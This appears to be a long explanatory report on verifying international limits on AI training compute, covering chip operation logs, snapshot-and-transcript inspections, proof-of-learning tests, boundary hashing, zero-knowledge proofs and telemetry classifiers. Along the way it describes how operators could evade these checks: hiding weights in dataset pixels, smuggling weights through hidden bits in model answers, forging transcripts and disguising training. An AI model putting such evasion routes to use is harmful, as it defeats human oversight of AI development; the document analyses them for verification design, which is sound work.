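| Event | Log of A | Log of B | Log of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | empty | empty |
| A sends its result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000 |
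| B performs 1,000 and C performs 1,500 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 1,500 |
| B and C send their results to A | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 1,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 1,500 |
| A performs 400 more and sends the result to C | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 1,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 1,500 |

After the fourth event, the true total is 4,500. With running totals, A would have 2,000 of its own and would receive 3,000 from B and 3,500 from C. Adding these three gives 8,500, which is too high, and keeping the highest gives 3,500, which is too low. The log gives 4,500. At the end, the totals are 4,900 for A and C and 3,000 for B. All are correct, because nothing that happened on the other chips after the second event has affected B's data.

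The log adds up all metered operations that, in Lamport's terms, "happened before" the chip's current state. In the toy run, exchanging gradients connects all sixteen chips at every step, so each chip's log would show the total for the whole run. That total would show whether the run had two copies of the model or 20,000, which one chip's own record cannot show.

The interlock reads the log before it passes on the data, so it could also refuse a message that would take the total over a cap. Chips that fail during the run pose no special problem, since their last reported counts remain in the other chips' logs. When developers save weights outside the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate containing the detailed log. With these certificates, a later run can combine several checkpoints without counting their shared sources twice.

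A chip may still be computing the end of a long message while it sends the beginning, so the log at the front would miss some of the work behind the data. Petrie and Aarne therefore let the interlock declare more than the current count, with a margin for work done during transmission. If the chip uses up the margin, the interlock stops the message. The interlock also has to hold back incoming data until the message is complete. This could require large buffers or slow training, because a hundredth of a second of incoming traffic at 100 gigabytes per second is a gigabyte, and developers deliberately overlap computation and communication to save time. The margin causes little trouble because the next, higher count replaces the inflated one, so the error doesn't accumulate.

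All of this assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates floating-point work across a whole fleet by combining the tensor-activity counter with the chip's clock frequency, without changing the developers' programs. This is encouraging for operators who want an accurate figure. If every local estimate is 5% too low, though, the total will also be 5% too low.

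### What the log costs

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session's identity, 12 bytes for its count, and one bit to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data. An eight-byte counter would overflow after about five hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 28 bytes per source, a log for a million chips is 28 megabytes, which they round to 30. The table shows how long it takes to send logs of different sizes over NVLink, a network card, and a link of 25 gigabits per second, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

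| Sources | Size of log | NVLink (900 GB/s) | Network card (100 GB/s) | 25 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 57 kB | 0.06 µs | 0.6 µs | 18 µs |
| 16,000 | 448 kB | 0.5 µs | 4.5 µs | 0.14 ms |
| 100,000 | 2.8 MB | 3 µs | 28 µs | 0.9 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 28 MB | 31 µs | 0.28 ms | 9 ms |

The paper argues that 30 megabytes is insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. This is true for a single one-gigabyte message, to which the log adds about 3%. But the log is just as long when the message is short. A chip in the toy run sends its partner a 400 × 500 matrix, or 400 kilobytes at two bytes per number. With a million sources, the log would be 70 times as large as the data. Sending it over NVLink would take 31 microseconds, while the chip computes a whole training step in 1.2 microseconds. Toy layers are unrealistically small, but tensor parallelism does require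 an exchange at every layer. The claim therefore holds for clusters of today's usual size and for large, infrequent messages, but is doubtful for very large clusters that exchange small messages.

As a simple improvement, each chip could send only the rows that have changed since its last message to the same partner, because few rows change between layers within a training step. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips in a single row. This brings back the risk of double counting if a chip's work reaches the same destination both through the summary and by another route, so the network would have to force all of a group's traffic through the summarising device.

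Restarts also lengthen the log. If Meta had power-cycled all 16,000 chips at each of the 466 interruptions of its Llama 3 run, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million sessions, or 209 megabytes. At a restart, it would make sense to replace the old rows with one signed total.

### What the total includes and what it misses

The log counts all work that could have influenced the data, even if it did not. For example, a company might use 16,000 chips for a day to answer customers' questions, then start a training run without switching them off. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, their logs would already total 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations when training began, which is over the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴.

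The operator can avoid this by power-cycling the chips first, which is legitimate because it erases whatever the earlier work left in memory. Keeping jobs separate while they run is harder. If two unrelated runs of 6 × 10²³ operations exchange even one small message in each direction, both logs will show 1.2 × 10²⁴. The interlock cannot distinguish a routine status report from half of a model. Automatic enforcement would therefore penalize developers for careless networking, and they would have to keep their jobs strictly apart.

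The logged count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne mention, as a possible exception, work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing out a chain of reasoning for training. Suppose ten chips each spend 1,000 operations attempting a problem, a program on each chip scores the attempt, and only the one successful chip sends its result to the training group. The group's logs then include only 1,000 of these chips' 10,000 operations.

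If one of the other nine chips later sends a successful attempt in the same session, its earlier failures enter the log too, because its row contains everything it has done since it was switched on. A developer could prevent this by restarting a chip after each batch of failures, which would waste time but require no tampering. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether failed attempts should count towards a threshold.

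### Data from outside the cluster

Every training run needs data that no chip in the cluster produced, such as training text from storage and questions from users. A developer could hide the results of an earlier run in such data, which Petrie and Aarne compare to laundering. The count in the new run's log would then start from zero, even though its model built on 10²⁶ operations from the earlier run.

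Their interlock treats outside data as a separate kind of source. It computes a hash of the data and logs it along with the amount. Someone later has to account for the data, for example with the audited dataset described in the previous section. For large datasets, the auditor would probably check random samples.

Random sampling is effective at finding model weights crudely hidden in a dataset. The largest Llama 3 model has 810 gigabytes of weights, which would make up 8.1% of a 10-terabyte dataset, so 100 random samples would all miss them only about once in 5,000 audits. This assumes the auditor recognises disguised weights. If the developer has spread them across the low-order digits of pixel values in millions of images, each sample might look like an ordinary photograph.

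The other remedy is to require a delay between hashing outside data and using it. The auditor only has to certify that the hash existed at some earlier date, which a public blockchain could also do. If all outside data must have been hashed at least three months earlier, a developer cannot feed one run's results straight into the next, because nobody can compute the hash of a result before the result exists.

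Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with chips that halt at 10²⁶ operations. They write that a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. Thirty months is slightly too high, because ten runs of 10²⁶ have nine three-month gaps between them, which add up to 27 months. The total reaches 30 months only if we add computing time, or if the developer also has to wait three months before the first run. The table assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and data that is ready for the first run.

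| Number of chips | Computing time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Including nine delays of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 24 months | 51 months |
| 100,000 | 3.8 months | 31 months |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 27 months |

The delay affects the largest developers most. With a million chips, it lengthens a 12-day run to more than two years. But a developer could keep its chips busy by rotating among many models while checkpoints wait, losing little computing time overall. The rule would therefore postpone the first forbidden model much more than it would reduce the eventual number of them.

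Much shorter delays may be enough to stop two clusters from training one model in parallel, since they would normally need to exchange gradients at every step. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds might be enough, and that the interlock could impose it itself if it had room to store the incoming data. A delay this short would do little against training methods that exchange data rarely. If two clusters synchronise once an hour, a five-second delay lengthens training by about 0.1%.

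A delay of months is impractical for live data, such as customers' questions, so the design lets small amounts in without explanation and keeps a running total. The allowance is hard to set. Ten gigabytes would hold only about 1% of the largest Llama 3 model, but all of a model with five billion weights. A service that handles a million conversations a day at ten kilobytes each would use that up in a day, and after 81 days it would have received as many bytes as the Llama model contains. A long-running service would therefore need either regular restarts or a much larger allowance.

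*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a way to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving a data centre. A device at the data centre's boundary would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspectors. They could later pick any hash and ask the operator to show, in a secure facility, that the matching data came from declared work. The device would also overwrite the unused parts of network messages and release the messages on a fixed schedule, so that neither the unused parts nor the timing could carry a hidden signal.

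Passive optical splitters let the operator and the inspectors each check the device's output with their own equipment, so the design doesn't depend on a guarantee processor that both sides trust. It does require physical monitoring of the whole building, because a single unmonitored cable would defeat it.

An operator could still hide information in a model's answers. Inspectors who repeat a computation to check it must tolerate small numerical differences between machines, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per word fragment. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 fragments per second, the operator could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Reproducing the computation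 exactly would lower the rate. They place no limit on information hidden in data entering the facility, so their device adds to the audits and delays but doesn't replace them.

### Declaring the computation as well as counting it

A FLOP total doesn't help with rules about training methods. For such rules, Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer between chips, along with the blocks of data it uses and produces. Linked together, these declarations form a compute graph that shows how each block was produced.

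If the program's path doesn't depend on its data, the developer can declare the whole graph in advance, and the guarantee processor can reject a forbidden program before it starts. Otherwise the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor spot-checks the results, and the interlock authenticates the transfers. If the check comes too late, the chip may have overwritten the evidence, but overly strict timing rules prevent the chip from doing several things at once.

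The graph is difficult to store because of its size. A single chip's kernel log grows by only about 10 kilobytes per second, but a cluster of 100,000 chips adds 1 gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes per day. A million chips add 10 gigabytes per second, which, according to the paper, is faster than a solid-state drive can write. One chip can store its own part for months, but not the whole graph. The operation log doesn't have this problem because each source takes up one row no matter how long it works, while the graph grows with every kernel.

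Each guarantee processor would therefore have to analyse its own part and pass on a summary, perhaps whenever the developer saves the weights. For some rules this is easy. To check that no chip used a banned kernel, each device needs to pass on only a yes or no, which the next device combines with its own. To check the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, two counts per source would be enough, provided each device could classify its own steps.

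Recognizing a training step is much harder when its operations are spread across chips. In pipeline parallelism, the chip that compares the output with the correct answers is not the one that updates the first layer, so a device would have to match operations on different chips to establish that they form a training step. Petrie and Aarne estimate that basic checks, such as the number of linked chips and the total FLOP, would take four person-years of work, and that exploring more sophisticated ones, such as whether reinforcement learning is taking place, would take at least ten. If a developer is willing to show inspectors the details, random snapshots of memory are a simpler alternative.

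### What has been built

Some of the parts exist. Network cards that encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second are on the market, and an H100 can encrypt its traffic to and from the CPU, with some added delay. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early-access software for confidential computing covered only a single server. A year later, Ansari still described the lack of support for work across many chips as the technology's main limitation, relying on an account from 2025.

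The interlock, the cluster protocol and the operation log exist as designs. Petrie and Aarne call their counting method a sketch and report no test of it on real chips. The existing prototype of a guarantee processor measures power from outside the data path, so it cannot attach a log to messages or block them. The 2024 memo predicted that a concerted effort would produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari's survey still lists verifiable claims from guarantee processors among the ideas without working prototypes.

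Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, and they leave tapping the traffic between chips for later work.

Independent counting is at an early stage even without the cryptography. The blog post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes tests of FLOP estimates for a training run on one server with two V100s, which are much older Nvidia chips.

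Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the separate parts of their design, from the enclosure to the automated checks, add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into a working system. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts are easy to fit to existing machines. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers build the parts into new products.

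## Reconstructing a run afterwards from stored snapshots and inspections

The operation log would add up a run's compute during the run, but it depends on interlocks that nobody has built. An older approach, which Shavit proposed in 2023, requires less of the chip. Each chip occasionally saves evidence of what it was working on, and inspectors later use that evidence to check the operator's account of its training runs. Later work on checking training records builds on this proposal.

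The approach targets operators who would break the rules only if they could still appear to comply. It can detect a forbidden run but does not halt it. In Shavit's examples, inspectors detect the run within 30 days of its end.

### Snapshots and transcripts

At random moments, the chip's firmware (its low-level built-in software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of memory that holds the weight shard to the host CPU, and computes a hash of it. The operator stores the copy. The firmware either keeps the hash in on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. If it sends the hash, the chip resumes only when the server confirms receipt. The operator cannot substitute a different copy later, because its hash would not match. The moments must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before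 each snapshot.

Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. This takes almost none of a single chip's time, but in a synchronised run the other chips may have to wait during each snapshot. A run on 16,000 H100s would produce 1,600 snapshots a day. An H100's link to the CPU carries 128 gigabytes per second counting both directions, so copying the chip's whole memory one way takes about 1.25 seconds. If each snapshot takes that long and all the other chips wait, the run loses about 33 minutes a day, or just over 2% of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would lose about 14%. Copying only the weights would reduce the loss.

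The operator also keeps a training transcript for each run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the run used it, and a series of checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence. Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors cannot otherwise tell whether a snapshot came from a small run or a large one.

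The operator periodically reports the hashes of its snapshots and transcripts. Inspectors then choose chips at random and either visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, compare the hashes it holds with the reported ones, and look for physical damage. Shavit accepts that a determined state could defeat a chip's security features but expects most such attacks to leave marks, so his design needs only hardware that shows tampering.

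Programs store their weights in different regions of memory, so Shavit suggests saving a copy of the compiled program with each snapshot to let inspectors work out afterwards where the weights were. He would also exempt some chips, including those used for scientific computing, until someone finds a reliable way to recognise training.

### Why one shard can expose a false account

One weight shard, like the rest of a chip's record, does not reveal the size of the run, because inspectors do not know how many other shards exist. The shard becomes useful when the operator has to explain how it was trained. Even at one bit per weight, the toy chip's shard of 500,000 weights has 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible values, yet training with particular settings and data produces nearly the same shard each time. Suppose the operator trained 20,000 copies but reports two, in a transcript that lists 800 examples per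 step instead of the real eight million. If inspectors rerun part of the training with the 800 examples, the resulting weights will normally not match the snapshot. A true transcript would match, but it would also list the eight million examples, from which inspectors can calculate the run's compute. The same transcript lets them check whether the run followed rules about data and training methods.

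Because inspectors hold only one shard, a forger might invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a transcript for a complete model. A forger who treats the shard as a standalone small network has no genuine history of how that network was trained. A forger who reuses the real history has to invent data that produces exactly the right activations and gradients at the shard's edges. Any invented neighbouring layers would also need a believable training history. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and it assumes that the shard contains weights from more than one layer, so it does not cover the toy chip, which holds half of one layer.

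An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. Inspectors can repeat that calculation, and an operator could not plausibly find a short seed that produces trained weights. Further training of an existing model would presumably have to refer to the transcript of the original run.

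Operators could also be required to record a hash of the settings and data before training starts. A forger would then have to commit to a false transcript before knowing which snapshot it must explain. This method does not readily work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Every chip in a large run is likely to hold incriminating snapshots, so inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period. It is easier to read in two steps:

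*q* = (*H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*)) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*ₘ))

*s* ≥ (ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)) × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

The right-hand column below shows his example of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

| Symbol | Meaning | PaLM example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 2.56 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | FLOP one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
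| *C* | Number of chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *q* | Chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run | 0.94% |
| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 90% |
| *s* | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | 245 |

To finish in 30 days, the run needs at least *H* / (*a* × *T*) chips, which is 988, or 0.99% of the operator's stock. Each chip takes three snapshots in that time on average, and the chance that it takes none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Multiplying 0.99% by 95% gives *q*, the chance that an inspected chip holds a snapshot from the run. The chance that *s* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ˢ, which falls below 10% at 245 inspections. Inspecting 245 chips every 30 days means inspecting about 2,980 a year.

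Some other entries in Shavit's table overstate the number of inspections needed. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same 100,000 chips, the table gives 60 inspections a year, but the formula gives about 45. For PaLM and an operator with 1,000 chips, the table gives 29 and the formula about 10. The differences are consistent with replacing ln(1 − *q*) with −*q*, a common approximation that is accurate only when *q* is small.

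When *H* is set to the legal limit, snapshots from the first *H* operations are not evidence of a violation, because the operator could legally have stopped there. The formula therefore counts only snapshots from the next *H* operations, and the 90% chance of detection applies to runs that reach 2*H*. To get the same chance for runs that only just reach the limit, inspectors have to set *H* to half the limit, which doubles their work.

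Changing the number of chips doesn't help the operator much in avoiding detection. A run on fewer chips lasts longer, so inspectors get more chances to find one of them. Shavit calculates that making a run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time leaves the expected number of snapshots unchanged but spreads them over more chips, which makes detection more likely.

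The more serious weakness is *C*, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know the operator has. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory in an international register, and notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size used for efficient training. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to one run, which inspectors can catch only by treating all the world's chips as one stock.

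### The estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit estimates the staff needed for such worldwide monitoring. He assumes ten million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

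These chip numbers are now dated. Shavit's table assumed that an operator had 100,000 chips in total, while in 2026 Cankaya and colleagues use the same number for a single data centre. The required number of inspections is proportional to the combined speed of all chips and inversely proportional to *H*, so the estimate is easy to rescale. The next table counts chips as H100 equivalents and keeps Shavit's other assumptions.

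| World stock (H100 equivalents) | *H* = 10²⁴ FLOP | *H* = 10²⁵ FLOP | *H* = 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 764 inspectors | 76 | 8 |
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 2,290 | 229 | 23 |
| 100 million | 7,640 | 764 | 76 |

The comparison with nuclear inspections holds for thresholds of 10²⁵ and above, unless the stock becomes very large. It fails for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed cap of 10²⁴, which would require about 4,600 inspectors with 30 million H100 equivalents and *H* set to half the cap. These figures exclude the people who would check transcripts or monitor factories. The figure of 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day, is also Shavit's guess, and he reports no trial inspections.

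### Checking a transcript without repeating the run

Repeating every training run would take as much computation as the original runs. Proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who trained a model, avoids this by checking samples. The inspector picks two successive checkpoints from the transcript and repeats the training steps between them, starting from the earlier one and using the listed data. If the result is close enough to the later checkpoint, that segment passes.

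An inspector who repeats only a few segments will usually miss a forger who falsified only a few. If ten of a transcript's 1,000 segments are false, an inspector who repeats ten at random has only about a 10% chance of picking a false one. Other attackers have fabricated training data that moves the weights from one chosen checkpoint to the next, so false segments pass even when the inspector repeats them.

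*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. It works because models tend to do unusually well on examples they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as the model's average error on examples it has never trained on, minus its error on a given example. In experiments with small language models (GPT-2 and Pythia), this measure was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the data, and then declined. If a transcript lists data that the model did not use, the peak is missing or in the wrong place.

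The same effect limits how much data an operator can claim to have trained on but secretly skip. For each example, the inspector measures how much the effect grew between one checkpoint and the next. The inspector then sets a threshold so that 10% of examples the model never trained on fall below it. Far fewer of the claimed training examples should fall below that threshold. If 4% do, the operator skipped at most about 40% of the segment's data, since about 10% of any skipped examples would fall below it.

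These tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch every attack published against proof of learning. The methods set the starting point and the data order through the random seed, to stop operators from choosing convenient ones.

They do not claim that the methods are provably secure, and they consider it nearly certain that an efficient check will miss a few changed examples. This is tolerable for a compute threshold, since a few examples hardly affect the total. It matters more for a ban on certain content, because a developer might need only a small amount of forbidden data.

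Treaty inspectors also face a stronger opponent than proof of learning was designed for. Someone falsely claiming to own a model wants to use less compute than its real developer did, but a state hiding a forbidden run knows the true transcript and might be willing to use twice the run's compute to forge another. Shavit therefore measures a checking method by the compute it takes to run and the minimum compute a successful forgery would take. He knew of no method with a proven lower bound on the compute needed for forgery. Inspectors do have one advantage, since the operator must hand over the transcript before knowing which tests they will use.

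Finally, Choi and colleagues' tests require the developer's data and weights, which developers don't want to show inspectors. Shavit proposes running the tests on a small neutral cluster with no outside connections. The operator loads the real files, the cluster checks them against the hashes reported earlier and runs the tests, and only the result comes out. The cluster would need chips similar to those used in the original run, and each chip type might need its own cluster.

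### Making training repeatable

Two runs with identical code and data usually end with slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the answer, and that order depends on how the chip happens to schedule its work. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, and a forger can hide changes within that tolerance.

Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports exact repeatability for a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s, with training 1.6% to 8.2% slower. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through attention, the operation that relates words to one another. That operation takes 23% to 82% longer in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the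 text. Repeatability is even harder to achieve with tensor parallelism, because the settings it requires for exchanging data between chips reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

Even then, a mismatch would not prove fraud, because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which suggests 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. They describe distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

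### Checking what crosses the data centre's boundary

Cankaya and colleagues' proposal to hash all traffic at the edge of a data centre, described in the previous section, uses no evidence from the chips. Suppose each hash covers 150 network messages, each carrying one word fragment, and a model gives two answers of 120 and 70 fragments. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 fragments of the second. If inspectors pick that hash, the operator looks up both customers' questions and sends them to the secure facility, which reruns the model on them and compares the hashes.

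The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If a fraction *m* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who make 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of 100,000 chips serving a language model at full speed would have to archive up to 1,260 petabytes of text and formatting per year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Inspectors would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures assume one word fragment per message, so putting more fragments in each message would reduce them greatly. It would also protect customers, because an inspector could otherwise hash every possible fragment in advance and read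 the answers from the hashes. For this reason, the paper recommends at least ten fragments per message.

The device handles only traffic that crosses the boundary, so the operator could train a model inside and keep it there, which is an important gap for a training treaty. Cankaya and colleagues leave the detection of hidden computation to other methods, such as comparing the declared work with the cluster's capacity. They also designed the system for a data centre that answers customers' questions, so a treaty would need another procedure for replaying training runs.

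### Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, an operator could prove that it trained a model as declared while keeping the data and weights secret, so inspectors would not need a neutral cluster.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they prove. Some prove that a model produced a given answer. Others prove that each training step was carried out correctly, and the earliest of these handled fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to a fixed model. A third kind proves one property of the training, such as that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on the number of training steps, because the proof does not cover how the model was trained.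 For the same reason, it cannot be used to verify that a developer stayed within a limit on training compute.

Proving every step is still far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. One existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights. These systems also convert the model's fractions to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs also usually make the training procedure public, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

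Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove random samples of the original calculation. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to the training data, the starting weights and a secret description of the model and its training step.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data, and the operator proves that it performed one full training step on them as described.
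3. During training, the chips hash six blocks of intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps owned by the auditor hash the messages between servers.
4. The auditor later picks a step and some of its results. The operator repeats that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

Proving a random sample of a result takes far less time than proving all of it. One of Llama 3's matrix multiplications involves about 550 billion multiply-and-add operations. At the speed the paper assumes, a cluster of 1,024 chips would take about 14 hours to prove the whole multiplication, but about seven seconds to prove 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. That sample will almost certainly include a wrong entry if 1% of the entries are wrong, but if only 0.01% are wrong, it will miss them all about 63% of the time.

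Each proof can also carry a running total of FLOP, and a run that exceeds its declared maximum can no longer produce a valid proof. However, the total covers only the run that the operator declared, so an undeclared run on other chips would not affect it.

The paper estimates that training would slow by 2% to 10%, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. It compares this with six to ten years for new security chips, though Petrie and Aarne think two to four years is possible for their own design. The slowdown and 36-month estimates are both optimistic. Most of the 2% to 10% is extrapolated from the test on eight chips to a model almost 60 times larger, and the figure leaves out the extra overhead of tensor parallelism.

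Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The paper's first target is one million weights, whereas the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. According to the paper, failure at this step would require a redesign. The protocol also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3, reinforcement learning, or runs across several data centres. The paper shows a plausible route to proofs that take little compute, but its title overstates what has been demonstrated so far.

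### What each approach needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper, considers these methods together with others that need no evidence from the chip. It draws on the literature, 18 expert interviews and the authors' analysis, and had not been peer reviewed. One option uses power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did. Secure chips then repeat samples of the declared work, and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for the estimated total. This could fill the gap in boundary hashing and zero-knowledge proofs, since hidden training would leave some of the computing unexplained.

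| Approach | Needed from the chip | Needed elsewhere | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts (Shavit) | Firmware that saves and signs hashes, and a casing that shows tampering | Chip register, inspectors, stored transcripts, neutral cluster | Design only |
| Tests of training data (Choi and colleagues) | Nothing new | Data, checkpoints and seeds, which inspectors can see | Experiments on small language models |
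| Boundary hashing (Cankaya and colleagues) | Nothing | Device on every outside link, guarded building, archive, replay facility | Slow software simulation |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Repeatable calculations and capacity for hashing | Taps between servers, stored weights, hardware to compute proofs | Small tests of some parts |
| Power accounting (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Nothing | Sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, trusted cluster | Literature and interviews |

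The approaches that require the least from the chip require the most access to the data centre. Because they need so little from the chip, they could be useful for the hundreds of thousands of chips that Shavit says companies had already bought by 2023, many without the security features his design requires. But a power meter or network device works only where inspectors have installed it. The snapshot scheme can at least detect missing chips, because an owner who cannot produce a registered chip for inspection has to explain where it went.

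The RAND paper's proposals for undeclared data centres include protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, each of which could also expose false claims about declared sites. The paper describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple to start, but says it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. It concludes that the technical methods would probably remain possible to circumvent until substantial further research is done.

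## Experiments on telling training from other work by watching one chip

Transcripts, boundary hashes and zero-knowledge proofs check the work an operator declares. To find undeclared training, inspectors would like a device that recognises training from a chip's behaviour. Such a device would also let a treaty exempt inference from limits on each chip's operations. One chip's record cannot show how large a run is, but it may support a good guess about the kind of work the chip is doing. Several research groups have measured how accurate such guesses are.

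Most of these experiments use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The researchers run many known jobs, record the chip during each one, cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds and label each window as training or something else. They then test the classifier on recordings they held back. A popular choice is a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power draw varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' answers.

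The results depend heavily on which recordings the researchers hold back for testing. If windows from one run appear in both the examples the program learns from and the test, it can score well by recognising that run, without learning anything general about training.

### Early results on a shared cluster

An early public dataset came from the TX-Gaia cluster. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), 224 of its machines had two V100s each, and the dataset contains readings such as processor use, memory use and temperature over time. Researchers labelled some of the AI training jobs by hand. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) tested a first set of classifiers on these jobs and invited others to build better ones.

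Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data of this kind have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Some of the data covered the whole cluster, including its power consumption and network traffic. The setting was also cooperative, so the figure doesn't apply to operators who hide their training. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power consumption. Researchers have since done both.

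### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, memory use and clock speed, which can be read once a second without measurably slowing the chip. They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, and 40 inference workloads. They also ran 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining (one of the paper's tables lists 16). The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip.

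The classifier received 166 summary figures for each 30-second window. Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. They kept all windows from one run in the same group. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the windows from AI training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. The paper presents these results as a baseline without disguises, but they cover 1,396 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones.

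This split tests the classifier on new runs, but usually of workloads that also appear among the examples. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari held back every run of one undisguised workload at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6%. With examples from eight chip models, the classifier labelled at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly on the ninth, but with examples from only one consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

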